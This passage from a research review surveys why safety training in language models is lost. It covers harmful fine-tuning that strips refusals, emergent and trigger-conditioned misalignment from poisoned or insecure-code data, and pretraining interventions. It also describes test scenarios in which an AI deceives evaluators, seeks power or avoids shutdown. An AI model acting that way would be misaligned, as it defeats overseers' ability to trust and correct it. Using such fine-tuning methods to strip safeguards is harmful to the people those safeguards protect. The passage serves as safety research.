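To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models, saved three successive versions of each, and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward alignment) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (inverse alignment). They took a lower training loss (prediction error) to mean that training in that direction was easier. The table compares the first and last versions.

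| Fine-tuning data | Model | Inverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Llama 2 7B | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| General instructions | Llama 2 13B | 0.184 | 0.235 |
| General instructions | Llama 3 8B | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| Safe answers | Llama 2 7B | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| Safe answers | Llama 2 13B | 0.246 | 0.261 |
| Safe answers | Llama 3 8B | 0.228 | 0.271 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which also included neighboring versions and a third dataset on truthfulness. But on safe answers, the gap was below 3% in five of the six comparisons for Llama 2. A lower loss can also mean that the target answers were easier to predict, regardless of which model was learning them. The earliest version had already been through some fine-tuning, so none of the models was trained back to its pretrained state.

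To test for rebound, the team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety scores dropped faster at first, then more slowly, and ended up lower. In further tests, the initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

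Extra pretraining has the effect the theory predicts. The effect of extra safety data is harder to fit to the formula, which implies that alignment from a larger dataset should weaken less under later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to the model's greater distance from its pretrained behavior. They may be right, but then distance is an important part of the explanation, along with the ratio of dataset sizes.

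Bach and colleagues looked for the same pull in individual training examples. They ranked 15,000 harmless examples by gradient, a measure of how strongly each one pushes on the model's weights, and fine-tuned models on 3,000 of them, chosen for high gradients, for moderate gradients or at random. They measured safety as a margin, the estimated amount of random disturbance to the weights that a model could take before it stopped refusing. After fine-tuning on high-gradient examples, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62% and 72% of their original margin, compared with 83% and 88% after fine-tuning on moderate-gradient examples.

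High-gradient examples also moved both models closer to their base versions, as elasticity predicts. Llama moved only partway, with a divergence of 0.51 from the base model and 0.14 from the aligned one. Every set had the same number of examples, so dataset size can't explain the differences between them. Many of the damaging examples asked for very short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones. This format mismatch may trigger much of the change, even if the model then drifts toward its pretrained behavior.

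### Whether safety is unusually easy to lose

The elasticity theorem is not specific to safety. If it is correct, a model should lose any behavior learned from a small dataset about as quickly as it loses safety behavior. Ji and colleagues' results suggest this, since the same rebound appeared when they trained models to write positive movie reviews and then negative ones.

A fair comparison would set lost refusals against another habit that developers taught late and with few examples. People often compare them instead with abilities that survive, such as programming. After Tian and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning, for example, average scores on a programming test fell only from 42% to 38%, but the models had learned to program from an enormous amount of code.

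In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and it gave the unrelated sentence in reply to new harmful requests too. It evidently learned the refusal much as it would learn any constant reply. Training on answers written for each request produced a much smaller gradient at the model's output layer, 7.3 compared with 58.6 for the fixed refusal.

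Zhang and colleagues conclude that stock refusals are "outlier" behavior, easy to learn and easy to overwrite. They tested this by training base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, pairing the harmful ones with either stock refusals or answers that explained the particular harm. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

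| Base model | Fixed refusals | Answers tailored to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Tailored answers left every model safer after the later fine-tuning, but mostly because the models were already safer before it. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with tailored answers, and Qwen lost slightly more. The experiment is stronger evidence that tailored answers teach safety well than that they make it last.

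Training models to refuse partway through a harmful answer didn't have a lasting effect either. Zhang and colleagues also tested this approach, following earlier work on shallow alignment by Qi, Panda and colleagues. With fixed refusals, the rates of harmful answers after the harmless fine-tuning were 76.4%, 85.2% and 82.0%, almost the same as without the extra training. Preference training made one version of Mistral much safer at first, with harmful answers only 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 75.4% after the harmless fine-tuning.

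So a model would probably lose many other shallowly learned habits about as fast as it loses refusal. Refusal may still be unusual because ordinary training data works against it so directly. Nearly every instruction dataset trains the model to comply, while few train it to do things like make arithmetic mistakes.

### Three readings of a lost refusal

Suppose that after fine-tuning on harmless office tasks, a model writes the forged sick note it used to decline. It may still register the forgery, but without this leading to a refusal. It may no longer distinguish the forged note from an honest email. Or its assistant may have become the kind of character who writes forged notes. Elasticity is compatible with all of these, because it concerns how far behavior moves and leaves open what changes inside the model. The three readings do make different predictions:

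| Reading | Inside the model | Other behavior | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is cut | Harmful and harmless requests still separate | Little else changes | Strengthen the signal that leads to refusal |
| Recognition is lost | The separation shrinks or disappears | The model also judges harm less well | Teach the distinction again |
| Another persona is selected | Harm is still readable, but signals for character traits shift | Honesty, advice and attitudes change too | Supply evidence of the old character |

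### What remains after harmful fine-tuning

Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning can remove almost all refusal while information about harm remains in the model. Across their five models, the estimated probability of opening an answer with one of 22 refusal phrases fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. In three of the models, they also trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes' AUC in the late layers stayed above 0.97, even though these models now complied with at least 97% of harmful requests on one test. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reaches a similar conclusion for harmless fine-tuning.

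This fits the interpretation that the link is cut, as does Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that the harm signal remains after refusal is lost. But Tian and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model. A new probe can find harm information even if it has moved, while the rest of the model may still rely on its old location.

The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54.4 degrees across the five models, and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine of 54.4 degrees is 0.58, so a mechanism still tuned to the old direction would receive only 58% of an equally strong signal along the new one, and only 31% at 72 degrees. Refusal could then fail because the signal and the mechanism no longer match, even though both are still present.

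Asif and Amiri (2026) argue in *RefusalGuard* that such displacement is the main cause. They described refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with a small set of directions instead of one, and tracked them while fine-tuning the model on a handful of harmful examples. Activations on harmful requests lined up less and less with the original directions. The researchers also estimated the refusal directions again from the fine-tuned model and found that they had shifted. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the internal structure behind refusal, and that general forgetting isn't an adequate explanation.

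The evidence for displacement is good, but the changes tracked in Llama all concern refusal. Fine-tuning might displace the directions for any recently learned habit in the same way, so the claim about forgetting needs a comparison with other such habits. The high probe scores also show that displacement isn't the same as losing recognition.

Tian and colleagues also selected neurons that responded to harm and found that 44% to 55% of them became less active after harmful fine-tuning. Because about half would become less active if the changes were random, this measurement is less informative than it looks.

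Some of the fine-tuned models' behavior also doesn't look like a return to pretraining. In an experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, Llama 2 and Gemma base models nearly always completed a refusal once their answer began with a full apology. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on malicious code and looked at the 32 requests on which it was at least 90% likely to start with a refusal. On 22 of them, it started to refuse but then gave harmful content. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that harmful fine-tuning can break a pattern that base models already have.

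The models Tian and colleagues had trained to comply with harmful requests also fully refused an average of 59% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, up from 4%. The models could evidently still refuse, but fine-tuning had badly disrupted which requests triggered a refusal. If it had simply switched refusal off, the refusals of harmless requests should have disappeared too.

The results suggest that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests, at least direct ones, but that the link between recognition and refusal is damaged. The damage seems to include changes in the harm signal itself. None of these probe tests shows whether fine-tuning preserves recognition of well-disguised requests equally well.

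### Restoring refusal without retraining

If part of the refusal mechanism is intact, it may be possible to repair a model without teaching it to refuse again. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took a refusal direction from a chat model before it was specialized for medicine, law or finance. They then wrote this direction into the specialized model's weights. The change has the same effect as adding the direction during use, with a strength that depends on the input:

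$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

Here h is the original output of part of a layer, r is the refusal direction and α sets the overall strength. Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. The push toward refusal should therefore be strong for a request to forge a prescription and weak for a question about dosage.

In a finance version of Gemma 2 9B, attack success on harmful finance requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. In a medical version, attack success fell from 20.0% to 5.4%. The drop was much smaller in a finance version of Llama 2 7B, from 8.5% to 7.1%. Across the five specialized models, refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers adjusted the strength separately for each model, so finding the right strength for another model might take some trial and error.

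After medical fine-tuning, Llama 2 separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly, and the layer studied sent about a quarter less signal along the refusal direction. Almost all of that loss came from a weaker signal arriving from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights, so strengthening the signal at that layer could bring refusals back.

The repair supports the idea that the later half of the link survives. It is weaker evidence that the original link was still in place, because adding a refusal direction can also make a base model refuse. It mainly shows that the specialized model can still turn the right internal signal into a refusal, and that the model keeps enough information about harm to control when the signal appears.

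A provider that runs the fine-tuning can also intervene during training. Tian and colleagues kept the model's first-token predictions close to those of the original while also training it on complete refusals to eight fixed harmful requests. With this protection, average attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 23%, compared with 95% without it. Attack success was 62% when they trained only the first token of the refusal instead of the whole sentence. The protection doesn't help with open models, because whoever fine-tunes them can leave it out.

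### When narrow training changes the character

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to refusal. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain this effect with the persona selection model. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is unlikely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the model toward characters who would also do harm elsewhere. They describe a similar effect unrelated to safety: a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering that the United States has 38 states, apparently because it had taken on a nineteenth-century character.

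The persona account also predicts that the reason for an action matters. In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate teaching purpose. These models passed the standard tests for misalignment. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that makes unwanted behavior look expected, so the behavior is no longer evidence of a bad character.

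Fine-tuning might instead damage the model generally, or teach it a loose association between certain kinds of prompt and bad answers, with no coherent character behind them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both possibilities in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, and its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions didn't fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

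General damage can't easily explain why a model would misbehave on questions about the sea but do as well as before on ordinary ones. An association with poisoned food alone doesn't explain it well either, because the misbehavior spread to subjects other than cooking.

The team found the same pattern after fine-tuning models on a mix of insecure code and good assistant answers. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. With only 20% insecure code, a harmless instruction to format answers like code raised the rates to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

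The control experiment, which trained models on insecure code requested for teaching, was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When questions resembled the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. If a legitimate request fully accounts for the insecure code, the simple persona account does not explain GPT-4.1's misaligned answers.

Inoculation prompts could become triggers. In one experiment, models were trained on data that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning, which favors the idea of learned associations. The results vary a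 good deal, since a different inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This idea fits the range of misbehavior better than a simple association between words and answers does. But it weakens the persona account's predictions, because the account now needs an explanation of which cues bring out which persona. The "router" that Marks and colleagues discuss is one possible explanation.

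Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of a good assistant. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions and fell to 0.41% even with the code-like format. Because a little training removed most of the bad behavior that a little training had installed, this is further evidence that rapid loss isn't peculiar to safety.

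It is less clear whether a change of persona also explains ordinary losses of refusal. In all three models Bach and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on low-gradient examples preserved more refusal and truthfulness than fine-tuning on moderate-gradient ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, attack success was 8.4% with low-gradient examples and 10.2% with moderate ones, and the truthfulness scores were 50.2 and 42.5. This hints at a change of persona, which would weaken both traits of a good assistant together, but general damage from stronger training could have the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to fine-tune a model until it stops refusing and then check whether it also becomes more deceptive or hostile in conversations that don't call for refusal.

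Hidden triggers make such checks harder. A developer who fine-tunes on data that includes some bad examples and then asks only standard questions may find nothing wrong, but the model may misbehave later when a customer writes in a style that resembles those examples. Testing therefore has to include prompts that look like the fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues found this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 as well as in OpenAI's models.

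## Experiments that change the pretraining data

LLaMA 1 and Qwen 1.5 were pretrained on different text, but they also differ in size, age and training method, so comparing them can't show which difference explains their refusals. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch, changing only part of the pretraining text and keeping the architecture and post-training the same. Any difference in how the finished models behave must then come from the text or from chance. This is the strongest test of what pretraining contributes, because probes and transplanted directions can only be used on a model that has already been trained.

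Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so it is hard to rule out that a result is due to chance. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the cost of each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models at about $35,000, and they could not afford to repeat their runs with different random seeds. Much of the text added in these experiments is also unlike anything on the web, so the results show how pretraining text can affect later safety, but not necessarily where an ordinary assistant's safety came from.

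*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) separates studies that filter out text from studies that add synthetic documents to shape a model's expectations. The distinction is useful because removing text mostly affects a model's knowledge, while adding it can affect how the model tends to behave.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested whether the web's many stories and warnings about dangerous AI make a language model behave worse when it plays the role of an AI. They trained four main versions of their model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems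 in high-stakes situations behaved well in one version's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. Other language models generated these documents in many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, and the model only had to choose A or B. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can build one that is faithful to the developers' goals, or one that appears faithful to evaluators but is loyal to the AI's own values. The team asked every question in eight formats, with the two answers in both orders.

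The synthetic documents described scenarios from 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for models that went through identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

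| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, new questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good AI examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Bad AI examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good AI examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
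| Bad AI examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |

The good examples reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions. They worked equally well on the new questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answer to each scenario. But the new questions were quite similar to the matched ones, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets.

The rise from 45% to 51% with bad examples is much weaker evidence. Each question appears with its answers in both orders, so a model that ignored the question and always answered A would score 50%. The unfiltered model also favored one position more than the other models did, so its 45% may reflect answering by position more than a preference for misbehavior. On the new questions, the bad examples made no difference. The version trained on them only in midtraining scored 67%, well above chance, which is better evidence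 that they can do harm.

Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 31%, also well away from chance. The training data contained little about AI, good or bad, so the model's tendency to choose the aligned action presumably came from ordinary writing about how people should behave. This fits the evidence that older base models decline some harmful requests even though their training data contained no chatbot refusals.

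If the persona account is right, stories about well-behaved AI systems should improve the final assistant. Tice and colleagues tested something close to this by adding fiction during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the scenario documents did. The team suggests that the scenario documents may have worked better because they resembled the test, or because so much of the fiction is plot and scenery. It may also be hard for a model this small to apply the example of a loyal companion to a question about deceiving evaluators. Whatever the reason, the result counts somewhat against the idea that a model that has learned a good character will behave well in every situation.

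### What post-training changes and what it leaves

The post-training consisted of about two million example conversations followed by DPO. Afterward, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 13% and 35%. So changing about 1% of the pretraining text still affected the model's behavior after full post-training.

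This persistence is less surprising because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, whereas the test is about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Models developed without the special documents can also reach similar rates. OLMo 2 7B, a more capable model, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time with the same instruction.

Surprisingly, the model that read bad examples throughout pretraining ended post-training at 21% (fourth row of the table), below both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, as earlier research on toxic text had found. But the model that read the bad examples only in midtraining ended at 42%, even though it had also learned what misaligned behavior looks like. The 21% model had also become more aligned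 early in midtraining, while it was still reading bad examples at the same rate, and the team has no clear explanation for this. Each version was trained only once, so it could be due to chance.

If the result is real, it complicates the view, expressed in Li and Liu's formula, that pretraining sets the starting odds and post-training shifts them by a fixed amount. On the matched questions, post-training reduced the odds of a misaligned choice by 38% in the unfiltered model and by 74% in the model pretrained with bad examples throughout, but left them unchanged in the model pretrained with good examples throughout. The comparison is rough, because the base models had a different prompt and most of the post-training was supervised, while the formula describes training on rewards. But it suggests that pretraining text can affect both a model's starting odds and how much it learns from post-training.

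The multiple-choice format limits what all of these results can show. Choosing the better of two written actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and none of the questions tests whether the model would refuse a user's harmful request. The test does seem to measure more than a habit of answering, because models that the team deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned scored much worse.

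The team also tested how durable the effect was by training all four main versions on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Every version became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. This fits the persona account, because enough examples of bad advice would overwhelm almost any starting odds. When the models were instead trained on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, they largely kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, with no sign of the return to pretrained behavior that the elasticity theory predicts.

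### Putting refusals into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters directly on harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used the scores to decide how to handle it. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote moderately harmful text to add context. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into essays on ethics. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that, when the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure could discard continuations likely to lead to the tag.

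Before any post-training, the standard base model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and their attack success rates fell to nearly zero. The difference reappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on grade-school math:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
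|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags and the search procedure | About 8% |

Only some of this improvement is evidence about elicitation. The refusal dialogues pair requests with the desired answers, so they are essentially safety training at an earlier stage. Their effect shows that a model keeps refusing for longer if it has seen many refusals during pretraining, but not that it could have learned to refuse from ordinary writing. Even the rewritten passages may carry some attitudes of the chat model that wrote them, which had itself been through safety training.

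Removing all the harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never encountered harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, since a model must recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. But the gap is only five points, and the filter also removed a good deal of other information, so the two models differed in more than their exposure to harm.

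When the team added the harm tags only during instruction tuning, attack success after the math training was about 30%, almost four times the rate with tags in pretraining. This fits the view that safety learned earlier is harder to remove, although the model with tags in pretraining had also seen far more tagged text. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one, so the gains did not seem to come from refusing everything, though the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in mistaken refusals.

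### When the safety data should begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety data works best when it is included from the first token. They used the same kinds of data and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Each model began training on safe text only, and they added the rewritten passages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all.

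With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started on the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the model trained only on safe text. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After further training on math, starting at 20% gave the most robust refusals. Starting from the beginning was best only with the search procedure that avoids harm tags, perhaps because the model needs a lot of training to predict the tag accurately. Models that got the safety data early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests.

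The start time also determined how much safety data each model read, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. This is fair, but we still can't tell how much of the remaining difference is due to timing and how much to chance, because the error bars for the safety tests come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining.

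Linear probes trained to separate safe from harmful web passages worked better the earlier the safety data started. The improvement was slight without harm tags and larger with them. The models whose probes worked best were not the ones that behaved most safely under ordinary generation, which is further evidence that better harm recognition does not always bring safer behavior. The probes are not a clean test of harm recognition, though, because the harm tags were based on the same kind of safety rating that the probes were trained to predict. The probes were also applied to web text, not users' requests.

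Tice and colleagues found that text about AI behavior can influence a model even when the exposure is brief and comes late in pretraining. In one version, they added examples of good behavior only in a final stretch amounting to less than 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the model that had read about ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding documents to an existing base model, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the boundary between pretraining and post-training.

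### Missing knowledge is not refusal

The most durable effect in this literature comes from removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon, aiming for a safeguard for open models that would survive retraining. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version they used a small classifier to review some of those documents. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

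The team tested for the missing knowledge with questions on related but less dangerous biology. On the multiple-choice questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a version of the test that hid the list of choices, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

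The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. Filtering still substantially limited what the models learned. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it withstood over ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated text did not give the models this knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects.

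But the protection disappeared when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models then did well, as the unfiltered model did, because they lacked the facts but could still understand and use them. Circuit breaking did help in this case, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood both retraining and supplied information.

A model that doesn't know how to do something differs from one that declines to do it. A model that has never read a medical document might willingly write a poor version of the forged sick note, and it would write a better one if the user pasted in a genuine note to copy. A model that refuses could have written a convincing note without that help. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no formal instruction tuning, and the main experiments measured knowledge rather than refusal, so the durability of those models is no evidence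 that refusal learned in pretraining would last as long.

Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than reversing a refusal, because it requires a large number of precise facts, and good data may be hard to get. Developing the biology datasets and tests used in this research reportedly cost over $200,000. Reversing a refusal takes far less information, since it only changes what the model does with knowledge it already has.

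O'Brien and colleagues compared two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove harmful and toxic content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for "propensities" such as toxicity or willingness to attempt a harmful request. A model can learn those tendencies from almost any text and needs no special facts to act on them. The comparison involves only two small models, but its results agree with the finding that training on only safe text doesn't make a model refuse more.

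### When later examples conflict

Developers want pretraining text to strengthen tendencies that post-training also encourages, and to determine how a model behaves where post-training gave no guidance. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the second possibility in models of up to 110 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other experiments. They continued training existing base models on synthetic documents, then gave them instruction tuning and examples of a particular task.

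The task takes place in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter favoring crews that have had less work. Another set described dispatchers that maximize profit. In the 8,192 task examples that followed, both motives led to the same choice, so the model could not learn from them which motive to adopt. The team then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

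When the task examples were left unchanged, midtraining almost completely determined the outcome. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on text about the charter, and maximized profit 92% of the time after midtraining on text about profit. Replacing 2% of the task examples with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced the charter version's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. The reverse change reduced the profit version's rate of maximizing profit from 92% to 46%.

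The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining, but comparing them by size is a little unfair. The other 98% of the task examples were compatible with both motives, so only these 164 showed which motive to follow in this exact task, and it was reasonable for the model to learn from them. This is still a practical problem, because real post-training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with the developer's intentions.

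This may also explain why the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. The post-training data contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it left the earlier tendency mostly unchanged, much like the examples that fit both motives. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful advice, which conflicted with good behavior, the advantage from the better pretraining text disappeared.

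The change appeared in the models' choices but not in their stated values. After the conflicting examples, the charter-trained model could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. But its choices had become more sensitive to price, and it abandoned the charter more often as the cost of following it rose.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that later examples never demonstrated. They trained models on task examples that consistently followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining on the charter. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without charter midtraining and 53% of the time with it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Midtraining helped, but both models still often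 chose wrongly. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents only described the two clauses instead of showing a dispatcher applying them. In a second invented setting, a fictional programming language, the models used undemonstrated rules less after fine-tuning than before it.

A comparable case in safety training would be a developer whose documents prohibit forged medical notes and fake references, but whose post-training examples cover only the medical notes. These results suggest the model might apply the rule about references, but the developer couldn't rely on it. Refusing harmful requests may generalize better than following an invented charter, because base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas nothing in their earlier training data would have prepared them for these trading rules.

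The effect of charter midtraining also depended on the type of post-training. In a Gemma 4 model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the next stage was training on supervised examples, but by only 8 points when the next stage was reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

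Studies from AI companies differ on whether the effects of midtraining survive this later training. According to Baines and colleagues, a 2026 OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues found that the effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that documents about its model's principles improved behavior on unfamiliar tasks and that the benefit can persist through reinforcement learning. The companies' methods may be better than the public ones Baines and colleagues could copy, and most conditions in the stress test had only one run. But a developer relying on midtraining would need to check the model's choices again after every later stage, because a model's ability to recite the principles does not reliably predict whether it will follow them.

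## Models that behave alike but were trained differently

Developers usually test a model's behavior to decide whether it is ready for the next stage of training, and they treat two versions that do equally well as interchangeable. For refusals, they are assuming that models with equal refusal rates are equally safe. Two research teams tested this assumption in 2026. Each gave copies of a model different training, brought their refusal rates to nearly the same level, and then gave them identical further training.

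### Six versions of one model

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it, each on a different dataset of 500 million tokens, which added about 1% to its training data. One dataset was ordinary web text. Another was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques and revisions of those drafts. The other four were web text with a different filter, documents about how AI should behave, mathematical web pages, and synthetic educational text.

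All six versions then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, but it reduced refusals all the same. The team calls this loss refusal erosion:

$$E(c)=R_{\mathrm{SFT}}(c)-R_{\mathrm{DPO}}(c)$$

After SFT, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets, and the safety version refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web version's rate by 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%, and the safety version's by 24.0, to about 64%, so the web version ended up refusing less often even though it had refused slightly more often after SFT.

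About two-thirds of the 8.2-point difference in erosion comes from one test set, XSTest, where the web version lost 51.9 points and the safety version 35.7. On AdvBench, they lost 11.7 and 8.4 points.

The safety version also lost less refusal under other kinds of further training, and so did a safety version of Pythia 1B, from a different model family:

| Model and further training | Points lost, web version | Points lost, safety version |
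|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, DPO on AI-rated answers | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo 2, DPO on human chat preferences | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| OLMo 2, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo 2, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DPO on AI-rated answers | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct arithmetic. Both versions learned to find greatest common divisors with about 59% accuracy, so the safety version's refusals did not persist because it learned less. DPO also changed the weights of both versions by almost the same amount. The two Pythia versions were less evenly matched after SFT, at 84.3% and 79.6%, and Lu and colleagues treat that result only as supporting evidence.

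### Which text helped, and when

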